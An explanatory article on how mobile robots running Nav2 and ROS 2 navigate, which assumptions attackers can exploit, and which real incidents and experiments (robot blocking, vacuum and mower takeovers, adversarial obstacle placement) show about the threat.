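# Attacks on robot navigation through the physical environment, and who should defend against them

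## How does a robot find its way, and what does it take on trust?

An attack on robot navigation is a deliberate change to a mobile robot's surroundings, or to the data describing them, that alters where the robot goes or whether it arrives. Mobile robots now move goods around factories and warehouses, work in shops and share pavements with pedestrians, without a human steering them from moment to moment. They compute their routes from a map and sensor measurements, so anyone who can change the map, the measurements or the place itself can influence the robot without touching its controls.

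Roboticists call the software that turns sensor data and a goal into motion the navigation stack. It covers localisation (estimating the robot's own position and heading), mapping, planning and control. Nav2, a widely used open-source example, runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS 2 is mainly a framework for passing messages between the many separate programs, called nodes, that make up a robot's software. According to Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report*, developers downloaded 984 million ROS packages in 2025, and ROS 2 accounted for 91.2% of downloads in October. Open Robotics' private list of ROS companies had grown to 1,579. The organisation describes its statistics as ballpark estimates, and downloads don't show how many robots are in use. The Nav2 project says that more than 100 companies trust its software.

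Suppose someone tells a wheeled delivery robot to carry a parcel from the post room of an office building to an office at the far end of the same floor. The robot has a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Its navigation software, Nav2, receives the goal as a position and heading on a map. A behaviour tree, a branching list of tasks with rules for what to do when one fails, then calls the other parts of the software in turn.

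### Sensing and localisation

A LiDAR scan is a set of distances measured at known angles. The software converts each distance and angle into a point in space and treats that point as solid. This is correct if the light travelled straight to a surface and straight back. Glass and mirrors are common exceptions. When a pulse passes through a glass door, the scan records the wall behind it, and when a pulse bounces off a mirror, the software places a point behind the mirror, where there may be nothing.

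The robot also tracks its motion by counting wheel turns and reading inertial sensors, which is called odometry. Odometry gives smooth, quick estimates, but small errors accumulate. In *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, a survey by people who maintain the ROS navigation software, Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023) drove a robot along a 541-metre route and combined its wheel and inertial data by two methods. The final estimates were 4.25 and 2.81 metres away from the position given by a laser-based localiser. Both errors are under 1% of the distance, but they are large enough to make a robot miss a doorway. The robot therefore needs an outside reference to correct the drift, and for most indoor robots on ROS 2 that reference is the shape of the building.

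Scan matching is the basic technique. Each scan is like a sheet of tracing paper with the robot at the centre and the walls drawn as dots. After rolling forward, the robot takes a second scan, then slides and turns it over the first until the dots line up as well as they can. The slide and turn that give the best fit show how far the robot has moved and turned. If the wall ahead was 5 metres away in the first scan and 4.6 metres away in the second, while the side walls stayed the same distance away, the robot has moved 0.4 metres forward.

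Comparing two scans shows how far the robot moved only if its surroundings stayed still. If a wall moved 0.4 metres towards a stationary robot, the scans would be the same as if the robot had moved 0.4 metres towards the wall. The surroundings also need enough distinct features, because in a long bare corridor the scans line up about equally well at many positions along its length.

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) builds on this idea by having the robot draw a map while estimating its position in it. SLAM Toolbox, which Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* names as the default SLAM program, matches each new scan against a rolling store of recent ones, first on a coarse grid and then on a fine one. It also looks for older scans taken nearby. When one fits well enough, the program treats the robot as having returned to a known place, links the two positions and adjusts the whole chain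 of positions to fit. This removes accumulated drift if the match is correct, but would distort the map if it is wrong.

Once a map exists, a delivery robot usually only has to find its place in it. Nav2 includes a program for this called Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (AMCL). AMCL keeps many guesses about the robot's position and heading. At each update, it moves every guess according to the odometry, with a little random variation, and scores it by how well the current laser scan would fit the map from there. It is more likely to keep guesses that fit well. Macenski and colleagues report accuracies of 5 centimetres or better in many practical environments. One of AMCL's two laser models explicitly allows for sensor noise, changes in the surroundings, failed measurements and random readings, and treats them all as matters of chance.

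Localization depends on a map that still resembles the building. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced Nav2, describes running two robots through a Spanish university for 22.8 hours. AMCL coped with moving people as long as enough laser rays reached walls that were on the map. Confidence in the position estimate sometimes dropped in long, repetitive corridors full of students, and the paper adds that many changes over a long period can also degrade localization.

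### The costmap

Besides its position, the robot needs to know where it can drive. Nav2 keeps this information in a costmap, a grid of the surroundings in which each cell, typically 5 centimetres square, holds the cost of driving through it. Costs run from 0 to 255, where 254 marks an occupied cell and 255 an unknown one.

Several layers fill the grid. The static layer copies in the walls from the stored map. A keepout layer can add zones that the robot's operators have forbidden. The obstacle layer adds what the sensors detect now. For every laser return, it draws a line from the sensor to the measured point, marks the cell at that point as occupied, and marks the cells along the way as free, which erases any obstacles previously marked there.

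In the 1980s, robots' grid maps stored probabilities, so a single odd reading had little effect. Nav2's obstacle layer does not use probabilities, and Macenski and colleagues write that its observations "are treated as absolute". This saves computing time and is sensible for an accurate sensor, such as a laser scanner, if its errors are rare and random. Nav2 still uses probabilities for sonar and infrared sensors, which its designers expected to be noisy.

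Last comes the inflation layer, which surrounds each obstacle with a slope of falling cost so that routes keep their distance. The formula is

cost = 253 · e^(−ω(d − r)),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the radius of the largest circle that fits inside the robot's outline, and ω sets how steeply the cost falls. With r = 0.25 metres and ω = 3, a cell 0.75 metres from a wall costs about 56. A single occupied cell therefore raises the price of a whole patch of floor around it.

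### Finding a route with A*

The global planner searches the costmap for a complete route to the goal. A common method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which ranks each cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n. The heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost, for example as the straight-line distance to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of the best complete route through n. A* keeps a list of cells to examine. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest f, calculates g for its neighbours and adds them to the list, or updates them if it has found a lower-cost route to them. The search ends when A* removes the goal from the list, and the planner then traces the route back from the goal to the start.

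A grid of twelve cells is small enough to work through by hand. The robot moves up, down, left or right, and each step adds 1 to g. h is the number of steps to the goal, ignoring the wall. Each entry below shows g + h = f.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | wall | not reached |
| Middle | start: 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | wall | goal: 5 + 0 = 5 |
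| Bottom | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The search first moves right from the start, because that cell scores 3 and the cells above and below the start score 5. There it meets the wall, and four cells tie at 5. A common tie-break favours the smallest h, which leaves the top and bottom cells of column 2. If the search tries the top cell first, it reaches a dead end. It then takes the bottom cell, passes under the wall and reaches the goal by a five-step path, without exploring beyond the top and bottom cells of column 1.

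A search method is complete if it finds a route whenever one exists. A* is complete on a finite grid with no negative costs, and it reports failure when there is no route. It is also optimal, meaning that it finds the lowest-cost route, if h never exceeds the true remaining cost. Such an h is called admissible. If a higher-cost route has reached the goal, it is on the list with its full cost as f. Some cell on the lowest-cost route is still on the list too, and its f is lower because h does not overestimate, so A* examines that cell first. Many implementations also require h to be consistent, which means that h(n) is at most the cost of a step to any neighbour plus that neighbour's h. A* then never has to revisit a cell it has finished with.

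The lowest-cost route is not always the shortest. In Nav2's plain A* planner, a step of length d costs d × (1 + w × c/c_max), where c is the cell's cost, c_max is the highest possible cost and w is a weight that the builder chooses. If the top cell of the wall in the example is opened, there are five-step routes both above and below. If the bottom cell of column 3 is then given half the maximum cost, with w = 2, a step into that cell costs 2. The lower route now costs 6 and the upper route 5, so A* takes the upper route even though nothing blocks the lower one. These costs only add to the distance, so a straight-line h stays admissible.

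In late 2022, Nav2's default planner, NavFn, used Dijkstra's algorithm, which is equivalent to A* with h set to zero everywhere. The university robots ran NavFn with A* instead. In a benchmark of 1,000 random trips, Macenski and colleagues found that NavFn took 61 milliseconds on average and that its routes were about 5% longer than the plain A* planner's. The routes are deliberately longer to keep the robot farther from obstacles. With either algorithm, the guarantee applies only to the grid, which may not match the corridor.

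### Driving, recovering and stopping

The local planner, which Nav2 calls the controller, converts the route from a line on a grid into speeds for the motors while steering round nearby obstacles. In the dynamic window approach, it lists the pairs of forward and turning speeds that the robot could reach in the next instant, extends each pair into a short arc and scores the arcs for progress, speed and distance from obstacles. It sends the best pair to the motors and repeats the process. Simpler controllers only follow the line, and if something blocks the way they stop until it moves or a new route arrives. The same box in a corridor can therefore make one robot swerve and another stop.

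Control also assumes that the wheels follow commands. Many robots have a time-out that stops the motors if commands stop arriving. *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, a developer's post on the Open Robotics forum, points out that this checks only whether a command arrived recently, not whether the robot is moving as commanded.

When planning or driving fails, the behaviour tree starts recovery behaviours. The university robots recomputed their route once a second. If they found no route, they cleared earlier obstacles from the costmap, and if the trouble persisted, they cleared everything, turned on the spot and finally waited. They used these recovery behaviours 168 times in 37.4 miles, without a collision. Clearing makes sense when a sensing fault has left the costmap "full of fake obstacles", as Nav2's guide puts it. It relies on the trouble being temporary and on the sensors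 soon putting the real obstacles back. The researchers' program also relied on the robots' waypoints being free, so on the rare occasions when a student stood exactly on one, the researchers had to ask the student to move.

The robot's last resort is to stop. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* bypasses the costmap and the planners and reads the sensors directly. *Using Collision Monitor* describes a demonstration with two zones in front of the robot. Enough sensor points in the outer zone cut the speed to 30%, and an obstacle in the inner zone stops the robot. Because the program runs on the ordinary processor, it has no hard real-time safety certification. Robots that need certification use a safety-rated scanner connected to a safety-rated controller. The bypass protects against planner errors, but not against false measurements if the monitor reads the same sensor as the costmap.

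### Messages, and two ways to interfere

All these stages exchange their results as messages, and a node that receives a position or a scan acts on it, even though the message may not come from the node it names. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft on the ROS 2 design site, includes among its threats an attacker who assumes a component's identity and one who alters messages in transit. It recommends that components authenticate themselves and that builders sign or encrypt messages, and ROS 2 has security features for this. A signature shows who sent a message but doesn't show that its content is true. In the draft's example, a robot follows an object using someone else's tracking program, at a speed proportional to the object's distance. If the program falsely reports that the object is very far away, the robot suddenly accelerates and may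 hurt its user. Stored files need the same caution, since anyone who can write to the robot's disk may be able to change its map or its limits.

An attacker can cause the same wrong decision in two ways. A physical intervention changes the robot's surroundings, for example with an added object, mirror, sign or light source, while a digital intervention changes the robot's data, messages or software. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Szvoren, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allows for obstacles that are "physical or virtual", but its trials with a walking robot altered only the costmap and left the room as it was. The two kinds of intervention differ in the access an attacker needs, and hence in the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

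The table sets out the stages of the delivery robot's journey with the assumption that each one leaves unchecked, or checks only in part.

| Stage | Main inputs | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reflected laser pulses, camera images | Each return comes from a real surface at the measured distance |
| Odometry | Wheel turns, inertial readings | The wheels grip and the sensors report the robot's real motion |
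| Scan matching and SLAM | New scan, earlier scans | The surroundings stood still; places that look alike are the same place |
| Localisation with AMCL | Scan, stored map, odometry | The map is current; mismatches arise by chance |
| Costmap | Stored map, sensor points, forbidden zones, estimated position | Occupied cells are blocked and free cells are clear |
| Global planner | Costmap, position, goal | The costs describe the real floor; the goal is genuine and unoccupied |
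| Local planner | Route, local costmap, speed | Nearby obstacles are where the grid puts them; the motors obey |
| Recovery behaviour | Failure reports, costmap | The trouble is a fault or a passer-by and will go away |
| Emergency stop | Direct sensor data | The sensor detects everything solid and nothing else |
| Messages between nodes | Data from other programs | The sender is the node it names, and its content is true |

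## Who would attack a robot's navigation, and with what means?

A threat model for the delivery robot starts with the people who might want it to fail, such as a thief who wants the parcel, a neighbour who objects to robots on the pavement, a business rival, or a hobbyist curious about what it will do. What each can achieve depends on what they know about the robot and how they can reach it.

### Aims, knowledge and access

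An attacker's mildest aim is to make a parcel arrive late. Blocking the robot is worse, because it cannot continue until a person frees it, and in a narrow aisle it may hold up every robot behind it. A thief might lead the robot to a quiet place before opening it. An attacker who wants a collision uses the robot's weight to injure people or damage property.

Others want to damage the reputation of the company, or of robots in general, and care more about reaching an audience than about the parcel. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a delivery robot and slamming it on the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI," drew nearly 2.5 million views, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), a New York Times report on a year of such incidents. Some of the people who do these things regard them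 as protest, so "attack" here describes only the effect on the robot.

A person can block a robot by standing in front of it, without knowing anything about it. A subtler attack needs some knowledge of the route, the map, the sensor model or the software, and much of this is easy to get. If a robot makes the same trip every day, anyone can learn its route by watching. Many sensors are recognisable from their housings, and Nav2's source code and default settings are public. The stored map is harder to obtain, but an attacker can get it from a data leak and use it to prepare a physical attack. A flaw in DJI's robot vacuums, described below, exposed floor plans of strangers' homes.

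Security researchers call an attacker who knows a system's inner workings a white-box attacker, and one who can only observe its behaviour a black-box attacker. An experiment with a white-box attacker shows how bad the damage could be, but it may overstate what a stranger without that knowledge could do.

Attackers' access to the robot varies just as much. A passer-by can touch the robot or rearrange its surroundings. Someone at the roadside with a laser or a radio transmitter can try to feed its sensors false signals from a distance. Someone on the network can send the robot messages, either over the same Wi-Fi or from another continent through the maker's servers. A malicious software component is already running on the robot, because a developer installed it or an attacker tampered with an update.

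The table compares these attackers. Its entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Attacker | Cost | Skill | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who blocks, tips or opens the robot | Almost nothing | None | Fairly high, since the person stands in front of the cameras |
| Person who leaves an object at a chosen spot | Almost nothing | Low for an obvious bottleneck, high for calculating the worst spot | Low, since the object may look like rubbish and the person can leave before the robot arrives |
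| Person with a transmitter or laser at the roadside | Moderate, for equipment | High | Low to moderate: the signal leaves nothing behind, but the attacker must be within range |
| Person on the robot's local network | Low | Low if the robot accepts messages without a login, otherwise high | Moderate, if the operator keeps network logs |
| Person using the maker's cloud service | Low, often the price of one robot | High for finding a flaw, much lower for repeating a published one | Moderate: server logs show an account, which may be stolen |
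| Author of a malicious software component | Moderate, mostly working time | High | Low to moderate: release records lead to an account, not always to a person |

The cheapest attacks affect one robot at a time and require someone to be physically present. A flaw in a cloud service takes skill to find, but it may let an attacker send the same command to thousands of robots.

Simple attacks are also easier to trace than they may seem. On California's Central Coast, a man on a bicycle knocked over a robot that was surveying pavements for a city. In a separate incident, another man struck two of the robots, and the second recorded him. Police identified two men as suspects after arresting them over unrelated incidents, according to CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks*. Starship Technologies told a Los Angeles broadcaster that its delivery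 robots carry 12 cameras and loud sirens, according to Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US*.

### The ROS 2 threat model

The delivery robot's software has a published threat model, the ROS 2 draft by Moulard and colleagues, which they last modified in January 2021. They warn that stopping every attack on its list would not make a robot secure.

Moulard and colleagues list six actors, the people and outside systems that interact with a robot: its user, its developer, another robot nearby, a remote operator, a developer of cloud services and the cloud service itself. They group the assets worth defending under privacy (sensor recordings and stored data), integrity (the robot harms nobody, doesn't damage itself and does its task) and availability (it answers commands and receives its sensor data in time). Attackers can reach these assets through six entry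 points: the channels between components, administration tools, remote applications such as a phone app, the system that delivers software updates, the sensors, and the computer's physical ports.

The draft then sorts threats with a scheme called STRIDE, named after six categories:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else;
- tampering with data or software;
- repudiation, or being able to deny having done something;
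- information disclosure;
- denial of service;
- elevation of privilege, or gaining rights that one should not have.

A threat can belong to several categories. A second scheme, DREAD, scores each threat from 1 to 3 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The five scores add up to between 5 and 15, and a higher total means a more serious threat.

The entry closest to a navigation attack is "An attacker spoofs a robot sensor", for example by replacing the sensor or manipulating its data connection. Its only STRIDE category is spoofing. It scores 12 out of 15: 3 for damage (the consequences could be massive), 2 for reproducibility, 1 for exploitability (the attack is difficult), and 3 each for affected users and discoverability. Altering a message between two components scores the full 15.

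Moulard and colleagues recommend giving each sensor an identifier, having other components check which sensor is sending the data, and signing the data as it moves through the robot. Their example of this entry for the TurtleBot 3, a small educational robot, is an altered USB connection that switches off the laser scanner under some conditions. They leave the countermeasure field for this example blank.

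All this concerns the sensor and its cable. If someone puts a mirror in the corridor, the right sensor sends correctly signed data about a misleading scene, and every recommended check succeeds. The draft comes close to covering this case when it lists sensors as entry points and when it warns, in one sentence citing a survey of attacks on image recognition, that people may try to inject malicious data through them. But the main threat table has no column for sensors as an entry point, and no entry for someone who only moves an object, adds a sign or stands in the way. The sensor entry also marks physical safety as unaffected, which is hard to accept for a heavy machine that steers by its laser scanner.

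The choice of robots probably explains part of the gap. A person steers the TurtleBot with a game controller, and the other robot in the draft is an arm that picks up and places objects. Neither has to navigate a building on its own. The six actors don't include a bystander either, unless "robot user" covers everyone who comes near the robot.

The scoring method could accommodate an attack such as blocking a delivery robot by standing in front of it. This might get 1 for damage, 1 for affected users and 3 for each of the other three criteria, since anyone can discover the attack and repeat it at will. The total of 11 would equal the draft's score for gaining access to a robot's remote application interface without logging in.

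### Blocked, tipped over and robbed

People have blocked, damaged and robbed robots in public places many times. There are also documented cases of people taking over robots in private homes and gardens through the network. In the cases described below, researchers or hobbyists found the flaws and reported them. The evidence for sensor spoofing against civilian ground robots, and for obstacles placed at calculated positions, comes from experiments.

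In July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* identifies them as Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous anti-car group. A car can't drive around a cone on its bonnet as it could a parked obstacle. A reporter from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, went out with the group, which stopped one Waymo car and one Cruise car in the middle of a street within 45 minutes. The activists knew from experience that company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free the cars.

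The activists timed the protest for the days before a vote by California's utilities regulator on letting both companies expand and charge fares. One of them said the group wanted more public discussion and for regulators to listen to the people affected, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. Waymo called the protest vandalism. A Cruise spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that it had little effect on the company's fleet. It may well have had little effect on the number of rides, but the activists were seeking publicity, and their posts drew millions of views.

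Delivery robots are slower, lighter and easier to reach. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, spent months standing in front of them to protest against their effects on jobs, privacy and public space. She estimated the delay at 10 to 15 minutes each time, according to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. On 14 October 2026, police arrested her and cited her for disorderly conduct. Head Topics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass* adds that she moves when the robot moves. A local planner can steer round a stationary obstacle, but it cannot easily get past one that keeps stepping into the new path. Starship's robots first try to go round a person who blocks them, then ask the person to move, and sound a siren if the situation escalates.

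A robot can also get stuck because someone refuses to help. In Washington state, a delivery robot asked a passer-by to press the button at a pedestrian crossing, but the man wouldn't, and shouted that the machines were taking people's jobs. Spider's Web, a Polish technology site, describes the incident in *Roboty z jedzeniem ofiarami agresji. Wandali nie obchodzi, że czekasz na kebsa* (2026), along with one in Leeds in which costumed partygoers threw a robot into the bushes. In Miami, a man tried to throw one off a bridge.

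Few figures exist on how often this happens, and they measure different things. Spider's Web reports that about 2% of deliveries ended in incidents in the start-up Kiwibot's 2020 tests on the Berkeley campus, and that each incident cost the company between several hundred and several thousand dollars. At that rate, an average loss of $500 per incident would add $10 to the average cost of a delivery. Serve Robotics claimed to have completed 99.9% of its deliveries in Los Angeles in 2023, according to Futurism's *Invasion of Food Delivery Robots is Driving People to Vandalism and Theft*. Both figures could be right, because a robot may be kicked and still complete its delivery. In October 2026, an analyst told the New York Times that roughly 5,000 robots were delivering across the United States, mostly without incident.

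Thieves have not needed to divert a robot to steal from it. One of the Los Angeles videos that Futurism describes shows a man reaching into a robot's cooler and taking the food while its siren sounds.

### Takeovers through the network

In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that proved he owned it. Fortune (2026) reports that the servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. The system checked that the token was genuine, but not which vacuum it belonged to.

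Azdoufal could drive the machines, watch and listen through their cameras and microphones, and see the floor plans they had made. He told The Verge that he had tried this with a friend (*The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*). He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it. DJI said it had resolved the problem, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that some concerns remained after the updates, including access to video without a PIN, and that DJI apparently paid Azdoufal $30,000.

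A robot lawn mower can do far more physical harm than a robot vacuum cleaner. On 7 May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris published several flaws in Yarbo's garden robots, which weigh about 200 pounds and can carry mowing blades. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how Makris, in Germany, took control of a robot that was mowing a field in upstate New York. He was tracking more than 11,000 of the robots worldwide.

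Three weaknesses made this possible. AHA!'s disclosure page *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes a hidden remote-login service on every affected robot, which could be reached over the internet through a relay and survived a factory reset. Every robot had the same administrator password, and Hollister reports that software updates restored that password if an owner changed it. *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that any device on the same network as the robot could send it control messages without logging in. INCIBE lists this flaw as critical, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

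Hollister lay down in the mower's path to see whether anything on the machine would prevent an accident. The owner of the house had agreed to the test. The blades were off, and the mower drove in reverse so that its tracks would reach him first. It climbed onto his body and stayed there until Makris backed it off. If the mower had any obstacle avoidance in reverse, it did not override a remote driver. The test doesn't show how the mower would behave when driving forward on its own.

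Makris told Hollister that after someone presses the red emergency stop button, an attacker can send another command to unlock it. This claim needs more caution because it was not part of the test Hollister described, although Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could mow down their owners* (2026) and TechSpot repeated it as established fact. Kenneth Kohlmann, Yarbo's co-founder, wrote in Yarbo (2026) that the "core technical findings are accurate", but did not mention the emergency stop. If Makris is right, the button protects people from a malfunctioning mower but not from someone who controls its software. The ROS 2 draft has an entry for attackers who trigger an emergency stop, but none for attackers who release one.

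Yarbo disabled the remote connections and reset the shared passwords, and later announced that the key security improvements were in place. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory on the mower's app and cloud service, that an attacker could send operational commands to the whole fleet. According to OffSeq's summary of the advisory, which has the same title, nobody had reported active exploitation.

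Other makers had similar problems in the same year. Olivier's *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance* (2026) reports 14 flaws in the services of Mammotion, another maker of robot mowers. Some of these flaws allowed remote takeover. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how a researcher took a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum and used it to control a second one he had bought. SharkNinja has fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it. The same article covers a Bluetooth attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. The researcher who found it believes it could spread from robot to robot, but he tested this only with two robots in one room.

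These cases expose a weakness in the DREAD scores. Moulard and colleagues gave unauthenticated access to a robot's remote interface the lowest mark, 1, for both exploitability and affected users. That may be reasonable for one robot in a laboratory, but when thousands of robots share a cloud service, a single flaw can affect all their owners.

Similar evidence comes from a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software, which a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened in December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could use 897 of its 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required them to touch the hardware. These figures don't show that physical attacks are rare, because nobody would enter a cone on a bonnet or a box in a corridor in the database as a software flaw.

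In all these takeovers, the attacker bypassed the navigation stack. Azdoufal and Makris could send driving commands directly, so they did not have to mislead a planner. Someone with the same access might also be able to change a map or a goal and let the robot drive itself to the wrong place, which an owner would be less likely to notice.

### Why spoofing is missing from the record

None of the reported incidents is a confirmed case of someone spoofing the LiDAR, cameras or satellite positioning of a civilian ground robot in ordinary use. In experiments, researchers have made LiDARs register objects that do not exist, and Szvoren, Liu and colleagues altered a walking robot's costmap to obstruct its route. The malicious software component in the ROS 2 draft does not appear among the incidents either.

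Motive is probably part of the explanation. A thief who can open a cooler by hand has no reason to build a laser spoofer, and a protester wants people to see the protest. But if a robot carries valuable goods behind a locked door, an attacker might spend more money and effort to avoid notice.

Successful spoofing might also go unrecognised, because robots sometimes crash without being attacked. In Chicago, two delivery robots drove into bus shelters and broke the glass, and Spider's Web mentions no interference in either case. A spoofed robot could crash in the same way. To tell an attack from an ordinary failure, an investigator would need the raw sensor data from the moments before the crash, and the company that runs the robot may be the only one that has it.

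## How can a well-placed obstacle defeat a correct planner?

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 metre per second and can take two routes from the post room to the office at the far end of the floor. A straight corridor is 20 metres long, and a route round the back of the building is 35 metres long. The routes meet only at their ends. On an ordinary day, A* chooses the corridor and the trip takes 20 seconds.

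Now someone leaves a crate in the corridor, and the robot can't get past it. If the crate is in the costmap when the robot sets off, the planner chooses the back route and the trip takes 35 seconds, which is 15 seconds longer than without the crate. If the robot has already driven 15 metres down the corridor when the crate appears in the costmap, it must drive 15 metres back and then 35 metres along the back route. The trip then takes 65 seconds, which is 45 seconds longer than without the crate.

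Of those 45 seconds, 15 pay for the detour, which nothing could have avoided once the crate was there. The other 30 are the price of finding out late. If the robot learns of the crate after x metres, then

delay in seconds = (35 − 20) + 2x.

The first term depends on the building, and the second depends on where the crate stands and how far ahead the robot can see. A robot that detects the crate from 5 metres away turns round 5 metres sooner and saves 10 seconds, but it can't detect a crate just behind a corner that early. A* plans correctly in both cases, because each time it returns the lowest-cost route on its current costmap.

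### Interdiction and the Canadian traveller

Operations researchers call the choice of the most harmful blockage shortest-path interdiction. They treat the building as a network of junctions and passages, in which every passage has a length. The attacker may close up to k passages, and the robot, knowing which ones, takes the shortest route that is left. The attacker looks for the set S of closed passages that achieves

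max (over S with at most k passages) of min (over routes P that avoid S) of length(P).

An attacker with a single obstacle can easily find the most damaging place to put it. An obstacle off the robot's shortest route doesn't lengthen the trip, so the attacker only has to try blocking each passage on that route, recompute the shortest route each time, and choose the passage that forces the longest detour.

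Placing several obstacles is harder than placing one, because the best pair may not include the best single obstacle. Suppose two doors, each 10 metres from the post room, lead into a hall. Three passages lead from the hall to the office, one of 10 metres and two of 15, and a separate route that avoids the hall is 60 metres long. The best single obstacle closes the 10-metre passage, which lengthens the shortest trip from 20 metres to 25. Adding a second obstacle to that one doesn't lengthen the trip further, since a 25-metre route always remains. But blocking both doors instead forces the robot onto the 60-metre route. For an arbitrary number of obstacles k, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives little protection to an office floor with a dozen doors, where there are only 220 ways to close three.

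Interdiction counts only the detour, because the robot knows about every closure before it leaves. The Canadian traveller problem adds late discovery. A driver has a correct road map, but snow has closed some of the roads, and the driver learns of a closure only on reaching it. Suppose that snow has closed at most k roads, and let L be the length of the shortest route that is still open. The driver tries routes in order of length and returns to the start after each closure. No attempt is longer than L, because the open route is always among the candidates. A failed attempt costs at most 2L, out and back, and reveals a new closure, so at most k attempts fail. The successful one costs at most L. The whole trip is therefore at most

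k × 2L + L = (2k + 1)L.

No fixed strategy can guarantee better. If k + 1 corridors of length L meet only at their two ends, an attacker who can predict the order in which the robot tries them can block the first k at the far end, and the robot then drives 2kL + L. Choosing at random helps a little. If the robot tosses a coin between two such corridors and the attacker cannot foresee the result, then with one corridor blocked the robot drives 3L half the time and L the other half, an average of 2L.

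Ordinary navigation software replans from the robot's current position after each closure instead of returning to the start, so its guarantee on total distance is weaker. A robot that has driven a distance T could retrace its steps to the start and take the open route, of length L, so its next plan is at most T + L long. In the worst case, the total distance can grow from L to 3L after one closure, 7L after two, and (2^(k+1) − 1)L after k.

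With one obstacle, both bounds allow a trip three times as long as the best possible one. The robot in the example drove 65 metres instead of 35, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio comes close to 3 when the alternative is barely longer than the corridor. If the back route measured 21 metres and the crate stood at the end of the corridor, the robot would drive 20 + 20 + 21 = 61 metres instead of 21. The interdiction calculation would give a delay of one second for that crate, but the real delay would be 41 seconds. A second route of similar length is therefore a good remedy only when the robot knows about the blockage in advance.

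### The A* experiment

Szvoren and colleagues, at University College London, ran the single-obstacle search against a simulated robot and a real one. Their malicious program runs A* to find the robot's route, then reruns it with an obstacle at each step of that route in turn. It adds the obstacle that produced the longest new route to the robot's costmap. The obstacle is large enough to force a detour but small enough to leave a way through, because the attacker wants the robot to arrive late without anyone noticing why. The attacker knows the map, the start and the goal, and either has a program on the robot or alters messages between the robot's programs.

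Planning once per step takes time, so the program searches while the robot is driving. A 20-metre route crosses 400 five-centimetre cells. Nav2's default planner averaged 61 milliseconds per search in the benchmark by Macenski and colleagues, so 400 searches would take 24 seconds, and the delivery robot would have arrived by then. An attacker who knows the route in advance can run the searches the day before.

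In simulation, a small wheeled TurtleBot 3 started from the centre of a warehouse and drove to each of 23 goals, three times undisturbed and three times under attack. The attack delayed it by 17.78 seconds on average, or 36.01%. The program mostly chose narrow passages and corners for the obstacle. Delays were largest on the left side of the map, where the robot had little room.

Travel time rose less steeply with distance under attack than without it. Szvoren and colleagues speculate about a "threshold effect" beyond which extra distance adds little difficulty. A simpler explanation is that one obstacle forces one detour, whose length depends on the nearest way round and has little to do with the length of the trip.

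The researchers ran the real trials on three small maps with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Map | Mean delay | Mean delay in per cent | Undisturbed trip (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 11.7 s |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 13.1 s |
| T-wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 16.3 s |
| Average of the three | 3.95 s | 32.49% | |

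The abstract calls the real-world delays "even more pronounced" than the simulated ones. The averages show the opposite, in seconds and in per cent. Only the tunnel supports the claim, because there the obstacle sent the robot onto a different route altogether. The other two maps average 5.7%. With three runs in each condition, a difference of 0.23 seconds on a 13-second walk may be chance. (The design adds up to 156 runs, although the paper gives 157.)

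The reported success rates, 91.3% in simulation (which matches 21 of the 23 goals) and 100% on the robot, mainly measure placement. The researchers recorded whether the obstacle was in the costmap before the robot reached the spot, and they attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared too late or in poor positions. The turn counts as a complete success even though nobody would notice the delay. If success required a delay of at least 10%, only the tunnel's average delay would qualify.

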